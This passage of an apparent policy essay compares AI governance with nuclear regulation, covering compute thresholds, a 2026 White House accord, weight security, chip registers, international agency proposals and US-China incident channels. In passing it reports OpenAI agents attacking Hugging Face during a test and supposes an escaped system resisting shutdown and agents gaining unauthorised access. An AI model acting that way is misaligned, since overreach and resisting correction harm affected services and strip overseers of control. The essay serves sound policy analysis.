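Researchers disagree about which way the compute threshold should move. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts revise it whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing, which would lower it. The paper notes that the European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few leading systems. A rising threshold is easier to enforce and may be enough to govern the first acquisition. But it would stop covering older systems just as more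 developers became able to build them, so it would do little about later acquisition.

### The White House accord

Companies can make voluntary commitments much faster than legislatures can pass laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promises in the one-page text to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

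The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Companies will therefore choose their own auditors, and one company's clean report may mean less than another's.

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. If they keep to the schedule, they will have outside auditors about a year before Illinois's audits are likely to start.

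Some voluntary nuclear rules lasted and others collapsed. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote its guidelines into their export laws, whereas the 1958 test moratorium ended after three years when the Soviet Union decided to test again. The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Until Congress does so, a company that falls behind its rivals can drop the commitments.

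### Rules that have to come first

A limit on training loses more of its effectiveness than any other rule when it is adopted late. If a government caps the size of training runs after a company has trained a transformative system, the company still has it. The cap can only hold back others, as the NPT did, and that is much less useful when the others are only a few months behind.

Tests before release come late, because the developer already has a working model by the end of training, or even earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the middle of a test, so a rule that applied only on the day of release would not have covered them. The voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026, under which the government can examine leading models before their public release, has the same limitation.

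Some newer provisions apply earlier in a model's development. New York will require large developers to submit a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Trahan's rewritten bill would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Belfield proposes starting before training. A company would have to notify the government of a large training run and, in time, submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do for their plants. Eventually it might need a regulator's approval.

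The Fermi reactor is a reason to start that early, because the AEC didn't make its definitive safety finding until the company had paid for the plant. A company that had spent billions on a training run would likewise put pressure on whoever tested the model, particularly if the government was counting on it to stay ahead of China.

Rules on the security of model weights also need to be in place before transformative systems exist, because a company cannot get a stolen model back. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a government would take the fourth or fifth. Congress made atomic data secret by law in 1946, after Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviet Union much of what it needed to build a bomb.

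### Rules that could still help afterwards

Other provisions deal with companies, machines and damage that will still be there after the threshold.

| Provision | What it could do if it came late | Nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection powers | Check systems that a company still controls and require changes | After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new rules on reactors that were already running |
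| Incident reporting | Warn other developers about a fault before they repeat it | Faults like the one at Three Mile Island had occurred elsewhere, but nobody had passed on the warning |
| Audit bodies | Provide trained reviewers who can raise problems the regulator has missed | The AEC's outside advisers pressed it to study molten cores in 1966 |
| Chip records | Show who has large amounts of computing power | North Korea's missing plutonium history shows the cost of starting late |
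| Liability | Compensate victims and give the next developer a reason to be careful | The Price-Anderson Act guaranteed compensation, but only 8 per cent of the worst estimated property damage |

All of this assumes that developers still obey the state. The NRC could revoke American utilities' licences, but the IAEA had no such power over North Korea. AI companies are currently more like the utilities, because courts can reach their offices, bank accounts and data centres. A company with a transformative system might be harder to discipline, even if it never openly broke the law. The AEC was lenient with reactor builders, and a government that depended on an AI company for defence or economic growth would have much stronger reasons not to enforce a rule that slowed the company down.

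Someone must also still be able to correct the system. A company that runs a model on its own machines can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. The EU's act relies on this control when it lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Such a request would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, just as the Partial Test Ban could not remove fallout that had already spread. Inspection and incident reporting are therefore far more useful for models that companies keep to themselves than for open-weight ones. They might not help at all if a system had escaped and was resisting attempts to stop it.

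Liability is also a weak deterrent to disasters whose damages would exceed a company's worth, because the company can't lose more than that. For ordinary accidents, though, a liability law passed years late could still affect how later developers behave.

Chip records are a borderline case. Inspectors can count chips at any time, but the count is less useful if many are already missing. The American government is finding chips hard to track. In November 2026 it put restrictions on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of helping restricted Nvidia chips reach China. The same month it issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on such chips abroad. A record of who bought each chip would not have shown these rentals, because the developers never bought the chips.

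Belfield describes a way to check how chips are used, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The check doesn't reveal the content of the work to the auditor. But it can test only chips the auditor knows about, so it also needs a good register.

### Nuclear institutions copied for AI

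National laws can't reach every developer, and several researchers have proposed AI equivalents of the international nuclear institutions. Belfield's plan is among the most complete. Under it, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonise national rules and monitor whether governments enforced them. The agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of leading models and moving on to agreed safeguards and trial inspections of data centres.

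Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would play the role of the NPT. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The agreement would begin with a unique identity for each chip and a common register, and later add random audits. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in one joint public-private project.

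He thinks chips suit this approach better than nuclear goods do. Each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better methods made huge data centres unnecessary or let developers spread training over many small ones.

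Politics may be a greater obstacle than technology. The NPT offered countries reactors in return for inspection, and the equivalent offer to China would be America's best chips. Congress is considering a bill to permanently ban their sale to China. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He added that China makes its own chips, which would also limit the pressure America could exert by refusing to sell.

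Chips for Peace, a 2024 proposal by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, offers a similar bargain. The United States and its allies would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. India used the help it received under Atoms for Peace to make plutonium for a bomb, which gives some reason to worry about sharing AI's benefits.

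Emery-Xu and colleagues propose NPT+, which would combine limits on who may have dangerous AI with norms on how the holders may use it. The norms would address a gap in the NPT, which did not forbid the five nuclear-weapon states to use their bombs. But they would not restrain AI agents that act without orders. The proposal would also divide countries into those that may have dangerous AI and those that may not, and non-nuclear states have resented the same kind of division in the NPT for more than 50 years.

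Governments could in principle agree on any of these schemes after the first acquisition of a transformative system, because the schemes are mainly meant to control later acquisitions. But governments would have to finish setting them up before rivals caught up, and Belfield expects that to take "years or decades". The IAEA needed almost 14 years from its founding to produce rules covering all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. On the 2027 timeline, little more than joint tests and perhaps a partial register of chips could be ready.

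A ban on superintelligence has to come before the threshold. An open statement of October 2025 called for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes how governments could enforce such a ban. They would limit how many advanced chips factories make, track each chip from factory to user, and build in hardware that shuts down any cluster that exceeds a set amount of computing. Like the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the proposal has the advantage of a simple rule, since any run above the limit would be a violation whatever its purpose. But some of the hardware does not exist in usable form, and countries that were behind would suspect, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that the ban was meant to keep them behind.

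Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals deter the leading state by threatening to sabotage its data centres. This also works only before the threshold, and only if the rivals can tell how close the leading state is to it. A government that misjudged this could attack too late, or start a war over an ordinary data centre.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project sets out in *AI 2040*, makes a similar threat part of an agreement. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and then delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the powers deliberately leave their computing vulnerable to destruction by one another. The project presents this as a recommendation, not its best guess about the future. It wrote a detailed story because it thinks most AI policies look worse once someone tries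 to describe how they would succeed.

Plan A reverses two features of nuclear policy. The NPT tried to limit how many countries had nuclear weapons, whereas Plan A spreads the ability to build advanced AI so that no small group has the only superintelligent systems. The Soviet Union objected to inspection partly because it would have shown the Americans what to bomb, while Plan A treats that kind of exposure as a guarantee that each side will keep its word.

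Publishing all research would make it harder for a government to prepare in secret to break the agreement, and it would address Bohr's complaint that secrecy breeds arms races. But it would also give a government that later broke the agreement much of the knowledge it needed, as the 1955 Geneva conference did for reprocessing. An agreement in 2029 comes only just in time in the scenario, and in reality it might be too late, because AI Futures expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

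### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Actual diplomacy is far more modest. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, though it kept the term "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

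In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that nobody has explained what these would be or when talks on them would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise would be very difficult to verify, because an outsider can seldom tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

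The incident channel is the most practical part, and it resembles the hotline of 1963. Washington and Moscow had the hotline working about two months after signing the agreement, but they only had to decide where to put the machines. An AI channel also needs a rule about what counts as an incident. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ widely on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests reporting any case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face crossed the border, it would clearly qualify under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's.

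Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to that government. New York's reports will go to an office inside the state's financial regulator, so the US federal government would have to arrange to receive them before it could warn the Chinese government.
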